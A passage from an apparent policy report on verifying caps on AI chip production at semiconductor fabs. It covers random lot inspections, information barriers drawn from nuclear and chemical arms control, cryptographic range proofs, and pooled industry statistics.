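Random opening is therefore good at catching large or repeated cheating, but inspectors would miss the theft of a single lot seven times out of eight. This is a serious weakness for AI chips because one lot contains about 64 times as many working dies as the 16-chip threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

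The calculation depends above all on the inspectors being able to choose from every lot in the fab. If they choose from the fab's declaration, they cannot find an undeclared lot. They need to choose from the physical carriers, including those inside machines and on the overhead tracks that move wafers around the fab. They also need to check the building against its plan first, to be confident that there is no second storeroom.

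The inspectors also need a way to recognise an undeclared lot. All the wafers in this fab carry the same AI chip, so a hidden lot looks like a declared one. Fabs normally engrave a code on each wafer, and the inspectors could compare it with a list that the fab had sealed before they chose which lots to open. A dishonest fab could copy a declared lot's code onto a hidden lot. To make this harder, the list could also give the location of every lot at a set time, when the fab would briefly stop moving carriers. If the inspectors recognised only half of the undeclared lots they opened, the probability of catching at least one would fall from 0.94 to about 0.73.

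An inspector could recognize AI wafers more easily if they were passed off as phone wafers in a fab that makes both. Once the first patterns are on a wafer, an inspector can tell 63 large rectangles from about 640 small ones without a microscope. But seeing the wafer would also reveal the size of the die and often the customer's identity.

The monthly figures treat each month's production separately, but a real visit would find three months of production in the fab at once. If 60 of the 1,200 lots were undeclared, inspectors who opened 50 would have a 0.93 probability of finding at least one, almost the same as before. This probability depends mainly on how many carriers they open and what share of the lots is undeclared, so a large fab would not need to reveal much more than a small one.

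Fabs would need to open the carriers in an enclosed station with a window, because air from outside a carrier could contaminate the wafers. If each carrier took ten minutes, 50 would take a little over eight hours.

### How the chemical industry reacted

The large American chemical companies supported inspections of their own plants. According to *Industry, business support CWC*, a Federation of American Scientists paper in favour of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the industry helped write the rules on inspections and confidential business information. The Chemical Manufacturers Association also ran seven full trial inspections at chemical facilities, so companies could see what an inspection involved while there was still time to change the rules.

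Greco found similar cooperation across the West. Industry associations backed the treaty in principle, insisted on protection for their secrets and met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva. Chemical companies in many industrialised countries were also used to strict health and environmental monitoring. The American government continued to consult the industry after the negotiations, and the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, told Congress that it had field-tested its declaration forms and revised them in response to the industry's comments.

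The companies also had a commercial motive. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join, so American exporters stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out. The treaty banned weapons that these companies did not sell.

The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) argued that as many as 8,000 American companies might face new reporting requirements, and that government-sponsored trial inspections suggested they could lose confidential information. At a hearing on 15 April 1997, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the treaty, while owners of smaller businesses stressed its burdens. The Senate approved the treaty nine days later by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional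 Research Service (2001). The US law implementing it included protections for business secrets.

The critics' fears about secrets do not seem to have come true. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a company losing a trade secret through an OPCW inspection in almost 30 years of visits. An early assessment by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, credited the inspectors with protecting business information while monitoring compliance. Greco wrote in 1991 that allegations of misconduct by IAEA staff had been few and not very significant.

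This record is encouraging but incomplete. A company may never discover that an inspector passed on a secret, and if it does, it may prefer not to tell its customers. Chemical inspections are also short. A routine visit to a plant that makes the least restricted chemicals lasts up to 24 hours and usually involves two to four inspectors. Regular checks on a fab's output would give inspectors far more opportunities to learn something valuable.

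### Why the drug industry objected

American drug companies took a different position when governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty with no verification measures. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, the industry's main association, PhRMA, acknowledged that many of its members' technologies could also produce biological weapons. But it feared that inspections would expose business secrets, damage the reputations of innocent companies and bring costly new regulation.

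Seachrist reports that life-science industry organisations would accept extensive declarations and challenge inspections, but opposed random and routine visits, which they considered useless for catching violators.

The bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself every 15 minutes, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. A few hidden cells can therefore grow into a large stock, and a count of what is in a plant today reveals little about what it could make next week. The slides also classify the arrangement of a production line as confidential business information. Covering individual machines would not hide that arrangement from someone who walked past them.

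Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and the talks collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The Arms Control Association replied that critics had misunderstood the protocol's purpose. The American government considered a treaty verifiable only if inspectors could detect a violation with high confidence before it became a military threat, and the protocol was never meant to meet that standard. The industry's objections matched the government's, but it is hard to tell how much they influenced the decision.

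### Which industry foundries resemble

For counting purposes, a fab is more like a chemical plant. Wafers don't multiply, and they take months to finish, so routine visits can find useful evidence. A foundry could not fairly argue, as the drug companies did, that such visits are pointless. If foundries accepted only challenge inspections, a verifier would have no regular count to base a suspicion on.

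Foundries, like drug companies, could lose trade secrets through inspections. The layout of a fab is itself valuable, and an inspector can do harm just by remembering a two-digit yield figure. Foundries also hold their customers' secrets, so protections that satisfy TSMC might not satisfy Nvidia or Apple.

Neither industry faced a limit on its main business. The chemical treaty left companies free to sell nearly everything they already made, whereas a production cap could stop TSMC from selling some of its most profitable products. TSMC might therefore oppose an agreement even if inspections revealed no trade secrets, and could cite secrecy because it sounds better than lost sales. The verifier could test whether secrecy was the real concern by offering stronger protections and seeing whether the objections changed.

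Trial inspections would test managed access better than further argument would. The chemical association held its trials at working plants with real secrets. The national trial visit described in the UNODA slides took place at a government-owned facility, where commercial secrets probably mattered less. A trial for chips would be most informative in a commercial fab, perhaps one running an older process. The foundry could hide a few lots, let inspectors look for them under managed access, and then ask its own engineers what secrets they could learn from the inspectors' notes.

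## Information barriers: instruments that report only an agreed answer

An information barrier is an instrument or computation that processes secret data and releases only an agreed answer, usually yes or no. It might hide the invented fab's yield, which managed access can't hide from inspectors who count both the fab's wafers and its working dies. For example, the barrier might count the working dies and show a green light if the total was within the declared limit, or a red light if it was not.

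Arms control researchers developed information barriers for nuclear warheads, because an owner may have to prove that an object is a real weapon without revealing its design. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by the two governments, defines an information barrier as a system of equipment and procedures. The procedures are needed because even a well-designed instrument gives no protection if someone can open it unobserved.

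### Why neither side trusts the box

The owner of the secret must be sure that the instrument reveals only the agreed answer, and the verifier must be sure that the answer is true. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the owner's check certification and the verifier's authentication.

A foundry would suspect an instrument built by the verifier of containing a hidden memory or radio, while the verifier would suspect one built by the foundry of containing a hidden switch that kept the light green. Each side would like to take the instrument apart to check it, but whoever last had it alone could have altered it. Glaser and colleagues expect the equipment to stay with the inspected party before use, which gives that party time to tamper. A further complication with TSMC is that it may have made the chips inside any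 modern instrument.

Joint design removes some of the suspicion, because the two sides agree on every component and line of software, and each can ask the other to justify any choice that looks odd. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss this approach for security devices on AI chips and think it would make a hidden weakness much harder to introduce. But agreeing on a design doesn't prove that a particular unit follows it.

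Random selection helps the verifier detect tampering. Suppose the fab delivers ten supposedly identical counters. The verifier picks one at random to install and takes the other nine away to dismantle. Those nine have never handled secret data, and the installed one never leaves the fab, so the verifier can't search its memory. If the fab tampered with one counter, there is a one in ten chance that the verifier installs it. If the fab tampered with two or more, the verifier will dismantle at least one of them. The method works only if the verifier can recognise tampering, which is difficult inside a microchip.

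Once the counter is running, it may sit in the fab for months, so both sides would put seals on it. A seal makes it hard to open the counter and close it again without leaving a trace, though it can't stop anyone from opening it. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that treaty hardware should follow the IAEA in aiming to reveal break-ins rather than make them impossible.

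Rivals who can't agree on one design could use two. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two processors with the same specification, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would be of little use, because the other would not produce the same extra output. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps one box inside another.

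### The UK–Norway plutonium meter

Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Because Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Britain from letting Norway learn anything useful for making them. The two teams therefore designed the whole instrument without discussing any secret data.

The instrument checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a piece of plutonium is above an agreed threshold. A high ratio indicates weapons-grade material. The exact ratio in a warhead may be secret, but whether it exceeds the threshold need not be. A detector records the sample's gamma rays, the electronics calculate the ratio from them, and the display shows only pass or fail.

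The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) held its first field test in June 2009, using two prototypes and substitute materials at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway. In autumn 2012 the teams measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, in samples of hundreds of grams with a range of ratios. They then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples. The 2015 paper says they used the results to evaluate how often the instrument would wrongly pass or fail a sample, but it doesn't give the rates.

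The teams built the electronics from standard commercial parts. They also wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in the programming language Ada and the other was in assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's instructions.

The UK-Norway Initiative calls its information barrier a research tool and warns that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. One difficulty arose in a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, where the host would not describe how the warhead containers were made or provide plans of the building. The inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals and detector would work, and they wondered whether the host could fake the measurement. A fab would raise the same doubts if it accepted a sealed counter but refused to say what was behind the wall.

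### Comparing warheads without taking a picture

The plutonium meter measures secret information and then conceals it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret information at all, so they drew on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their example, Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice and finds that they match, so he is fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out how many came from either one.

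*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applied a related idea to radiography. Its calculations indicated that neutrons could distinguish a genuine warhead from one with material missing while revealing nothing about the genuine one. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), by Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, reported a laboratory test of the principle.

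The detectors were glass tubes filled with a gel containing tiny liquid droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay in the tube, so they add up over several exposures. Suppose a tube would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way, but only 500 behind a genuine warhead. In private, the owner first exposes the tube to enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles. The inspectors then place it behind the warhead and run the agreed exposure. A genuine warhead brings the total to 1,200 in this tube and every other, whatever the warhead's shape. The inspectors see the same count across the tubes, apart from random noise, which they could have predicted beforehand.

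A cheating owner could load a set of tubes to match a fake. The inspectors therefore decide at random which set goes with which object, including a reference warhead that they already believe to be real. If there are *n* objects in total, and β is the chance that a mismatched object and set pass the test anyway, the chance of getting away with the best version of this trick is at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

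With ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 0.19, and repeating the test lowers it further. When a fake fails, some of its image appears in the tubes, so anyone who cheats also risks revealing secrets.

Philippe and colleagues used a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead, with no nuclear material. The cubes sat under a metal hood, with a row of seven tubes behind them. An identical pattern gave a flat result. The team easily detected three altered patterns: one reversed, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was much closer to passing. A genuine object would produce a result at least that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors who raised the alarm only when that probability was below 1% would have accepted the altered pattern. The team recommended a tighter test or more repetitions for differences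 of this size.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, noted in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the method shows only that the objects are alike, so they could all be empty containers. The inspectors need another reason to trust that at least one is a real warhead, such as having picked it from a deployed missile. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which tested a different method, reached the same conclusion about every technique that compares objects with a reference. The method in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) hides the design with a physical filter in the neutron beam, and it also needs a genuine weapon to start from.

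The Sandia team also found ways an honest owner could accidentally reveal secrets. If the object is slightly out of position, its edges show up in the result. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspectors see the owner's preparatory exposure, which is a negative of the warhead. Even errors too small to notice in one test could add up to an image over many tests.

### Software that shows only listed chemicals

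Chemical weapons inspectors already use an information barrier. They analyse samples with an instrument that separates a mixture into its components and records a kind of fingerprint for each. Before the treaty came into force, an analyst looking for a weapons agent had to study the whole record and might discover the company's other ingredients. According to NIST, the American standards agency, this risk was a critical issue for the United States and many other countries. Steve Stein, a NIST scientist, began developing a solution in 1995.

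The resulting software, AMDIS, extracts the fingerprint of each component and compares it with a library of chemicals that matter under the treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the procedure to American companies in a 2006 bulletin. The software displays any component that matches a listed chemical by more than 80% and shows nothing about the rest of the mixture. The company may have the analysis done on its own equipment, with AMDIS installed. The American officials who escort the inspectors also normally propose that the company first analyse a sample from the same point without the inspectors present, so it knows what they will find.

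That rehearsal reassures an honest company, but it would be risky in a fab because the operator could privately test whether a trick worked on the sealed counter before using it on the inspectors.

AMDIS protects less than the UK–Norway instrument does. The equipment still records everything in the sample and stores the data on a computer, so the company depends on the software and the later handling of the file to protect its secrets. The restricted mode also limits inspectors. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* acknowledges that it can keep chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample, and that the library may not contain the chemical a plant is making. It describes false positives as part of the biggest challenge, because a wrong accusation has political consequences.

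The software was also slow to reach routine use. The treaty body accepted it after the convention took effect in 1997, but by mid-2006 inspectors had taken samples at commercial plants only a few times. An eighteen-month trial of regular sampling began that July.

### A counter at the exit

These methods suggest three devices, which the following design exercise fits to the invented fab. The simplest is a sealed counter at the hatch through which finished wafers leave the production floor. At the end of each month, it would show only whether the wafer count was within the declared limit.

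Fabs already use light beams to detect which of a carrier's 25 slots contain wafers. The counter could combine such a sensor with a scale. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so weighing a carrier whose empty weight is known would distinguish 24 wafers from 25 without opening it. Neither sensor records the pattern on a wafer, so leaked data would expose little.

The counter would have to be very accurate. If it missed one wafer in 10,000, it would miss about one a month in this fab. That wafer would hold about 41 working dies, more than twice the 16-chip threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With two sensors, a wafer would go uncounted only if both missed it. A cheat also couldn't predict random errors, so they would be of little use. Taking wafers out through a second exit would be much more useful, so inspectors would still have to watch the other doors.

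The counter also can't distinguish a wafer of AI chips from one of phone chips, or a good die from a bad one.

### An imager that recognises registered designs

A sealed camera could help identify the kind of chip being made. It would photograph a die on a finished wafer, compare the image with references stored inside the camera, and report only whether the die matched a registered design.

A low-resolution camera would be safer than a sharp one because even a stolen image could not reveal the detailed circuit. If each pixel covered a square 50 micrometres wide, an image of the 814 mm² AI die would have about 326,000 pixels. It would show the main blocks of the chip, which is probably enough to tell one product from another, but each pixel would be more than a thousand times as wide as the finest wires.

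What the imager checks for matters more than its optics. The chemical software checks for forbidden substances and can miss one that nobody has listed. Similarly, if the imager checked only for registered AI chips, it would report no match for an unregistered AI chip, just as it would for a phone chip. The fab should therefore register every design it makes, and any die that matches none of them should trigger an alarm.

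The verifier then has to confirm that the design registered as a phone chip is one. This is another form of the Sandia team's objection, but it is easier to answer for chips than for warheads. Once the phone is on sale, inspectors can buy one in a shop, take out the processor and use it as the reference. Until then, the agreement could treat any large unreleased die as an AI chip, although this would count some other chips against the fab's limit.

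A fab could also try to disguise an AI chip by making its upper metal layers look like those of a registered networking chip. Infrared light passes through silicon, and engineers already use it to examine circuits from the back of a die. A second camera, using infrared behind the wafer, would make the disguise harder but would also record more of the customer's design.

An optical version of the preloaded bubble tubes might avoid storing an image. The fab would make a filter that was dark where a genuine die reflected a lot of light and clear where it reflected little. Light reflected from a genuine die would pass through the filter as an even grey. As with the warheads, a small misalignment would reveal edges.

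### Proving that output is within the limit

The third device is a sealed computer that reads the fab's production records and reports only whether total output is within the limit. It may be impossible to build one that both sides trust enough. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, lets two parties run agreed code on data that neither shows the other, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that it is unlikely to hold against all state-level attackers.

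Cryptography can replace most of that trust. The fab does the calculation on its own computer, then proves to the verifier that the result is correct. Suppose the agreement allows the invented fab to make 410,000 working AI dies a month, and the fab made 409,500 in 400 lots.

The fab first commits to the number of working dies in each lot. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: the verifier can't see the number inside, and the fab can't change it later. For a count *x*, the fab picks a random number *r* and sends the verifier

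C = g^x · h^r mod p

Here *p* is a large prime number, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by it. The numbers *g* and *h* are public, but nobody knows which power of *g* gives *h*.

For example, with p = 23, g = 4 and h = 9, a count of 3 and a random number of 5 give C = 6. A count of 2 and a random number of 1 also give 6, so someone who sees only C can't tell which count is in the envelope. With numbers this small, the fab could find both pairs and later claim whichever suited it. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, for which no ordinary computer could find a second pair. A large quantum computer might find one, which would let the fab change the number it had committed to, but even that computer could not work out from C which count the fab had used.

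The verifier next adds up the counts without seeing them. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside, so the product of all 400 is a commitment to the month's total, *X*:

C₁ · C₂ · … · C₄₀₀ = g^X · h^R mod p

where *R* is the sum of the random numbers. With some extra steps, several companies could find a joint total in a similar way.

Then comes the range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. The fab has to show that the unused part of its allowance, d = 410,000 − X, is not negative. The verifier can make a commitment to *d* by dividing g^410,000 by the product above. The fab writes *d* in binary, as a sum of powers of two:

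d = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2¹⁸b₁₈

Each *b* is 0 or 1. In this case *d* is 500, but the fab always uses 19 digits so that the length reveals nothing about *d*. It commits to each digit separately, and the verifier checks that the digits combine to give *d*. This rules out a negative *d* because the arithmetic wraps around, like a clock on which one hour before midnight is 11. If the total were one die over the limit, *d* would be far too large for 19 binary digits.

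Finally, the fab must prove that each digit really is 0 or 1, without showing which. If a digit is 0, its commitment is simply B = h^s for some random number *s*, so the fab has to show that it knows *s*:

1. The fab picks another random number *t* and sends T = h^t.
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. On heads the fab reveals *t*, and on tails it reveals t + s.
4. The verifier checks that *h* raised to that number gives T on heads, or T · B on tails.

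A fab that doesn't know *s* can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so it fails each toss half the time. Its chance of passing 20 tosses is less than one in a million. The verifier learns nothing about *s*, because it sees either *t* or *t* + *s*, never both. A standard extension lets the fab prove that the digit is either 0 or 1 without revealing which.

Marleau and colleagues describe a similar exchange with square roots, and warn that more complicated statements could take hours or days to prove. A range proof is simple enough for an ordinary computer to finish in a fraction of a second. The verifier learns only that the fab's entries add up to no more than 410,000.

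### Connecting the numbers to real wafers

The proof covers only the numbers the fab entered. If a wafer lot has 1,024 working dies and the fab enters 945, the proof will still be valid, even though the total is wrong. The proof also cannot reveal that the fab omitted a wafer lot. Only physical checks can show that the entries describe real wafers.

As with the sealed list of lots under managed access, the fab has to commit to its entries before the inspectors choose any carriers. Once they have chosen, the fab opens a separate commitment to each lot's identity code. If it can't open the commitment for a lot, that lot is undeclared.

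Checking the number of working dies is harder, because opening that commitment too would reveal the fab's yield. A lot of 25 wafers has 1,575 dies, so if defects are random, the yield of one lot is usually within two or three percentage points of the average.

A sealed counter could do the check instead. It would count the lot's good dies as they left for packaging, issue its own commitment to that count, and give only the fab the random number used in the commitment. If the counter's count equals the fab's, the fab can prove it by revealing the difference between the random numbers in the two commitments, without revealing the count to the verifier. The fab would also have to destroy the lot's rejects in front of the inspectors. Otherwise it could leave good dies among the rejects and collect them later.

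Suppose the fab wants to hide 31,500 working dies a month, as in the earlier example of an understated yield. If it spreads them evenly, the reported count for every lot is about 79 dies too low, and an accurate recount of any one lot exposes the discrepancy. If it instead reports 31 lots as complete failures, inspectors who recount 50 of the 400 lots at random have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the falsely reported lots.

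### Objections from the factory floor

A fab manager would worry first about contamination, as with shrouds, and would want to test any device for weeks before allowing it near open wafers. A scale that weighs closed carriers mostly avoids this problem. The imager needs a line of sight to the wafer, so it could be placed in the enclosed station where inspectors open carriers, or used through the window of a machine the fab already has in use.

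A day of downtime at the hypothetical fab would delay about 333 wafers, worth about $5 million at the assumed price of $15,000 each. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lock that engages when processors disagree. This makes sense for a single AI chip, but it would be a bad rule for a device that could stop a whole factory. If the counter fails, it should let wafers through, and inspectors should seal the finished lots in a storeroom until someone has counted them by hand.

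Sensors can also record more than their designers intended. A counter that logged when each wafer carrier passed would reveal when machines broke down and how quickly the fab recovered, even though it recorded no process recipes. Designers can prevent this by choosing sensors that can't collect much, storing only a running total, and letting the fab destroy the memory when the device is retired.

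Even the agreed answers can reveal secrets if the verifier can ask repeatedly. The invented fab can make at most 630,000 working dies a month. A verifier who could ask whether output was above any number it chose could find the exact figure in 20 questions by starting at 315,000 and halving the remaining range each time. The agreement therefore has to fix the question and how often the device answers it. A fixed limit reveals little if it is well above normal output, but the gap also gives the fab room to make undeclared chips. The imager needs a similar rule, because anyone who could load references freely could use it to test guesses about an unreleased chip.

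The parties also have to decide what happens after a red light, which may mean cheating, a dirty lens or a clerical error. If the only response is a public accusation, the verifier will be tempted to make the test too lenient. A second test on another unit, followed by managed access, would give an honest fab a chance to clear itself.

### How close the devices are to use

Ansari sorts hardware for governing AI by readiness. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The ratings below apply this scale to the three fab devices. They are rough estimates, not Ansari's.

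| Device | What already exists | What is missing | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit counter | Slot sensors, scales and seals | A unit that both sides have certified and authenticated | Near-term |
| Die imager | Wafer cameras and image-matching software | A tested barrier, and trusted references for unreleased chips | Requires R&D |
| Output proof | Range proofs, which the cryptocurrency Monero has used since 2017 to hide payment amounts | Sealed counters to check the entries | Near-term |

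The recent proposals by Ansari and by Aarne and Petrie mainly concern devices in or around AI chips, not instruments for the fabs that make them. Baker had already named privacy-preserving checks on AI hardware as one of two main preparations for a treaty. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are also the least mature. Experts disagree widely about whether rival states could rely on such hardware. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic expect it to be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible.

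Fab instruments face the same problem of trust but have practical advantages. An instrument in a fab doesn't have to fit on every chip. It can be as large as a cupboard, and guards from both sides can watch it. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. Fab instruments would avoid most of the second delay, because only a few plants make the most advanced AI chips.

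## Aggregated reporting: totals in place of company data

Aggregated reporting means releasing a total instead of the individual figures behind it. It needs no sealed equipment in the fab, and chipmakers have pooled their sales figures this way for decades. A verifier that received similar totals for AI chips would know roughly how many the industry had made, but it would be less likely to notice that one fab had made too many.

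### Four kinds of total

Foundries can add up their figures across firms, products, sites or time. Each kind of total hides a different secret and leaves the verifier without different information.

| Added over | Example | Secret it hides | What the verifier loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | AI chips made by all foundries | Each foundry's output and market share | Which foundry made too many |
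| Products | All AI chips made by one foundry | Each customer's orders | Which designer is accumulating chips |
| Sites | Output of all of one foundry's fabs | How busy each fab is and how well it is running | Which building to inspect |
| Time | Output for a whole year | Launches, breakdowns and the climb in a new process's yield | Early warning |

A total across products is useful only if it leaves out ordinary chips. Suppose the invented fab split its wafers evenly between its AI chip and the 1 cm² phone chip from the earlier yield example. It would make about 205,000 working AI dies and 3 million working phone dies a month. Hiding 31,500 AI dies would lower the combined total by only 1%.

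Totals also do little to keep yields secret. If a fab released annual totals for both wafers and working dies, they would reveal its average yield, just as inspectors' counts would. The totals would hide only how the yield changed from month to month.

### When a total exposes a firm

Statistical offices face a similar problem when they publish totals, such as the combined turnover of a region's mining companies. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), gives three common rules for deciding when a total is unsafe to publish. In these rules, *X* is the total, *x*₁ is the largest firm's contribution and *x*₂ is the second-largest firm's contribution.

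- Under the minimum frequency rule, a total is unsafe if it covers too few firms, usually fewer than three. If there are only two, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's.
- Under the dominance rule, a total is unsafe if the few largest firms contribute more than a set percentage of it.
- Under the p-percent rule, a total is unsafe if X − x₁ − x₂ is less than *p* percent of x₁.

The p-percent rule protects the largest firm's figure from the second-largest firm, which can estimate it most closely. The second-largest firm subtracts its own contribution from the total, which gives an estimate that is too high by the amount the remaining firms contributed. The rule requires this error to be at least *p* percent of the largest firm's true figure.

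Suppose three foundries make 900, 70 and 30 units, and someone publishes the total of 1,000. The total passes the minimum frequency rule because it covers three firms, and it passes a dominance rule that limits the largest firm to 90% of the total. But the second foundry can subtract its own 70 units and get 930, only 3.3% above the leader's true figure. The total therefore fails a 10% rule, which would require the smallest foundry to make at least 90 units. The smallest foundry can subtract its own 30 units and get 970, which is 7.8% too high. An outsider who knows only the total overestimates the leader's output by only 11%.

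The real foundry market is slightly less lopsided. By TrendForce's figures, TSMC has 72.5% of foundry revenue and Samsung has 5.9%, which leaves 21.6% for everyone else. That remainder is about 30% of TSMC's share, so a total for all foundry revenue would easily pass a 10% rule. In the most advanced logic for AI processors, TSMC's share is around 90%, so the total would fail if the second-largest producer had more than 1% of the market. Totals across firms would therefore hide company data least well for the products that a treaty would cover.

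National totals can also reveal one company's output. OECD's *The chip landscape* finds that the ten largest chip companies had about half of the world's wafer capacity in 2025, but that share includes memory and older chips. Production of the most advanced logic chips is more concentrated. TSMC makes nearly all of Taiwan's and Samsung nearly all of South Korea's, so each country's total would be close to one company's figure. Withholding Taiwan's figure would not help if readers could work it out by subtracting the other countries' figures from a world total. Statisticians deal with this by withholding a second figure, but with only three or four producing countries, few figures would be left.

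A treaty could give the total only to governments, but the governments could do the same subtraction. China could ask SMIC for its output, and the United States could ask Intel. *Magnitude tabular data* warns that a company that feels exposed may refuse to answer the next survey, or give false figures if the survey is compulsory.

The US Commerce Department published several results of its 2021 survey as medians. A median protects a dominant firm better than a total does because it doesn't depend on how far that firm is above the rest. But a production cap limits total output, which nobody can calculate from a median.

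### How chipmakers have pooled their data

The longest-running programme, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), has 50 member companies and 40 years of sales data. Members send their revenue figures to outside firms, so WSTS never receives an individual company's revenue. WSTS's *Partners* lists these firms as Topserve.ch in Switzerland for Europe, the accountants Grant Thornton Taiyo for Japan, and Moss Adams in California for the Americas and Asia-Pacific. They add up the figures for each region, query any that look implausible, and pass on only the regional totals, which Moss Adams combines into world figures.

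According to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*, a company that submits its data on time receives a report covering more than 150 products in four regions. This gives members a reason to take part, because they can compare their own sales with the market's. WSTS adds estimates for companies that don't report. Competition law limits what members may learn about each other, and WSTS's *Information Management* forbids them to discuss future prices or inventories at its meetings. A treaty would need similar limits on its reports to keep foundries from using the data to coordinate prices.

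Rival countries accept this kind of pooling. The World Semiconductor Council (2026), which brings together industry associations from China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Europe and the United States, used WSTS data to put global chip sales at $795.6 billion in 2025. Its members also pool data on emissions and workplace safety. The sales figures would be of little use to a verifier, though, because revenue doesn't show how many chips a company made.

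A second programme, Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), came much closer to what a verifier would need because it counted wafers. It began in 1994 with the support of five industry associations, and by 2009 it had 27 large chipmakers as members. SICAS (2009) explains that each company reported its wafer capacity and wafer starts every quarter, by region, to outside data collectors. A central collector combined the figures and released only world totals, even to members. The reports broke the totals down by the fineness of the process and showed foundry capacity separately. In the second quarter of 2009, foundries had capacity for 288,300 wafers a week, in 200 mm equivalents, and used 83.1% of it.

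TSMC, the smaller Taiwanese foundry UMC and the memory maker Nanya left the survey in 2011. TSMC told the trade newspaper EE Times that it considered detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process generation, to be trade secrets (*SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report*, 2012). UMC said that it left because it would have been the only Taiwanese contract foundry still in the survey, and the results "would have reflected a data pool of one". Bill McClean, president of a market research firm, estimated that the survey covered 88% of world capacity in the 1990s, 70% before the Taiwanese companies left and 57% afterwards. The American industry association that published the reports ended them after the fourth quarter of 2011.

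TSMC still published its overall use of capacity in its quarterly results, so it was objecting to the breakdown. This is discouraging for a treaty, because AI chips are made with a few advanced processes and the verifier would need that same breakdown. A treaty could stop TSMC from leaving by making its reports compulsory, but the totals would still expose the company's data.

Companies' own publications can also undo the protection that pooling gives. After TSMC and UMC left SICAS, *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (Design & Reuse, 2011) added the two companies' published figures to the SICAS totals to make them comparable with earlier ones. When a total includes a company that publishes its figures, anyone can instead subtract those figures and learn more about the companies that publish nothing.

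### Adding up numbers that nobody shows

WSTS members have to trust the firms that collect their data. Secure multi-party computation removes this need by letting companies calculate a total together without showing their figures to anyone. For a sum, the method is simple enough to do by hand. In this example, the three foundries from before, A, B and C, keep only the last four digits of every sum, so 12,345 becomes 2,345.

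1. Each foundry splits its figure into three shares. It picks the first two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its figure, after dropping any digits beyond the last four.
2. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two foundries.
3. Each foundry adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the result.
4. The three announced results add up to the total.

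| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 900 units | 4,217 | 8,350 | 8,333 |
| B's 70 units | 1,904 | 5,561 | 2,605 |
| C's 30 units | 9,128 | 3,046 | 7,856 |
| Announced result | 5,249 | 6,957 | 8,794 |

A's shares add up to 20,900, for example, which leaves 0900. The announced results add up to 21,000, which leaves 1000. B has seen only one of A's shares, 8,350, and because that number was random, B can learn nothing about the 900 from it. B and C could reconstruct A's figure by pooling everything they knew, but they could do that anyway by subtracting their own output from the total.

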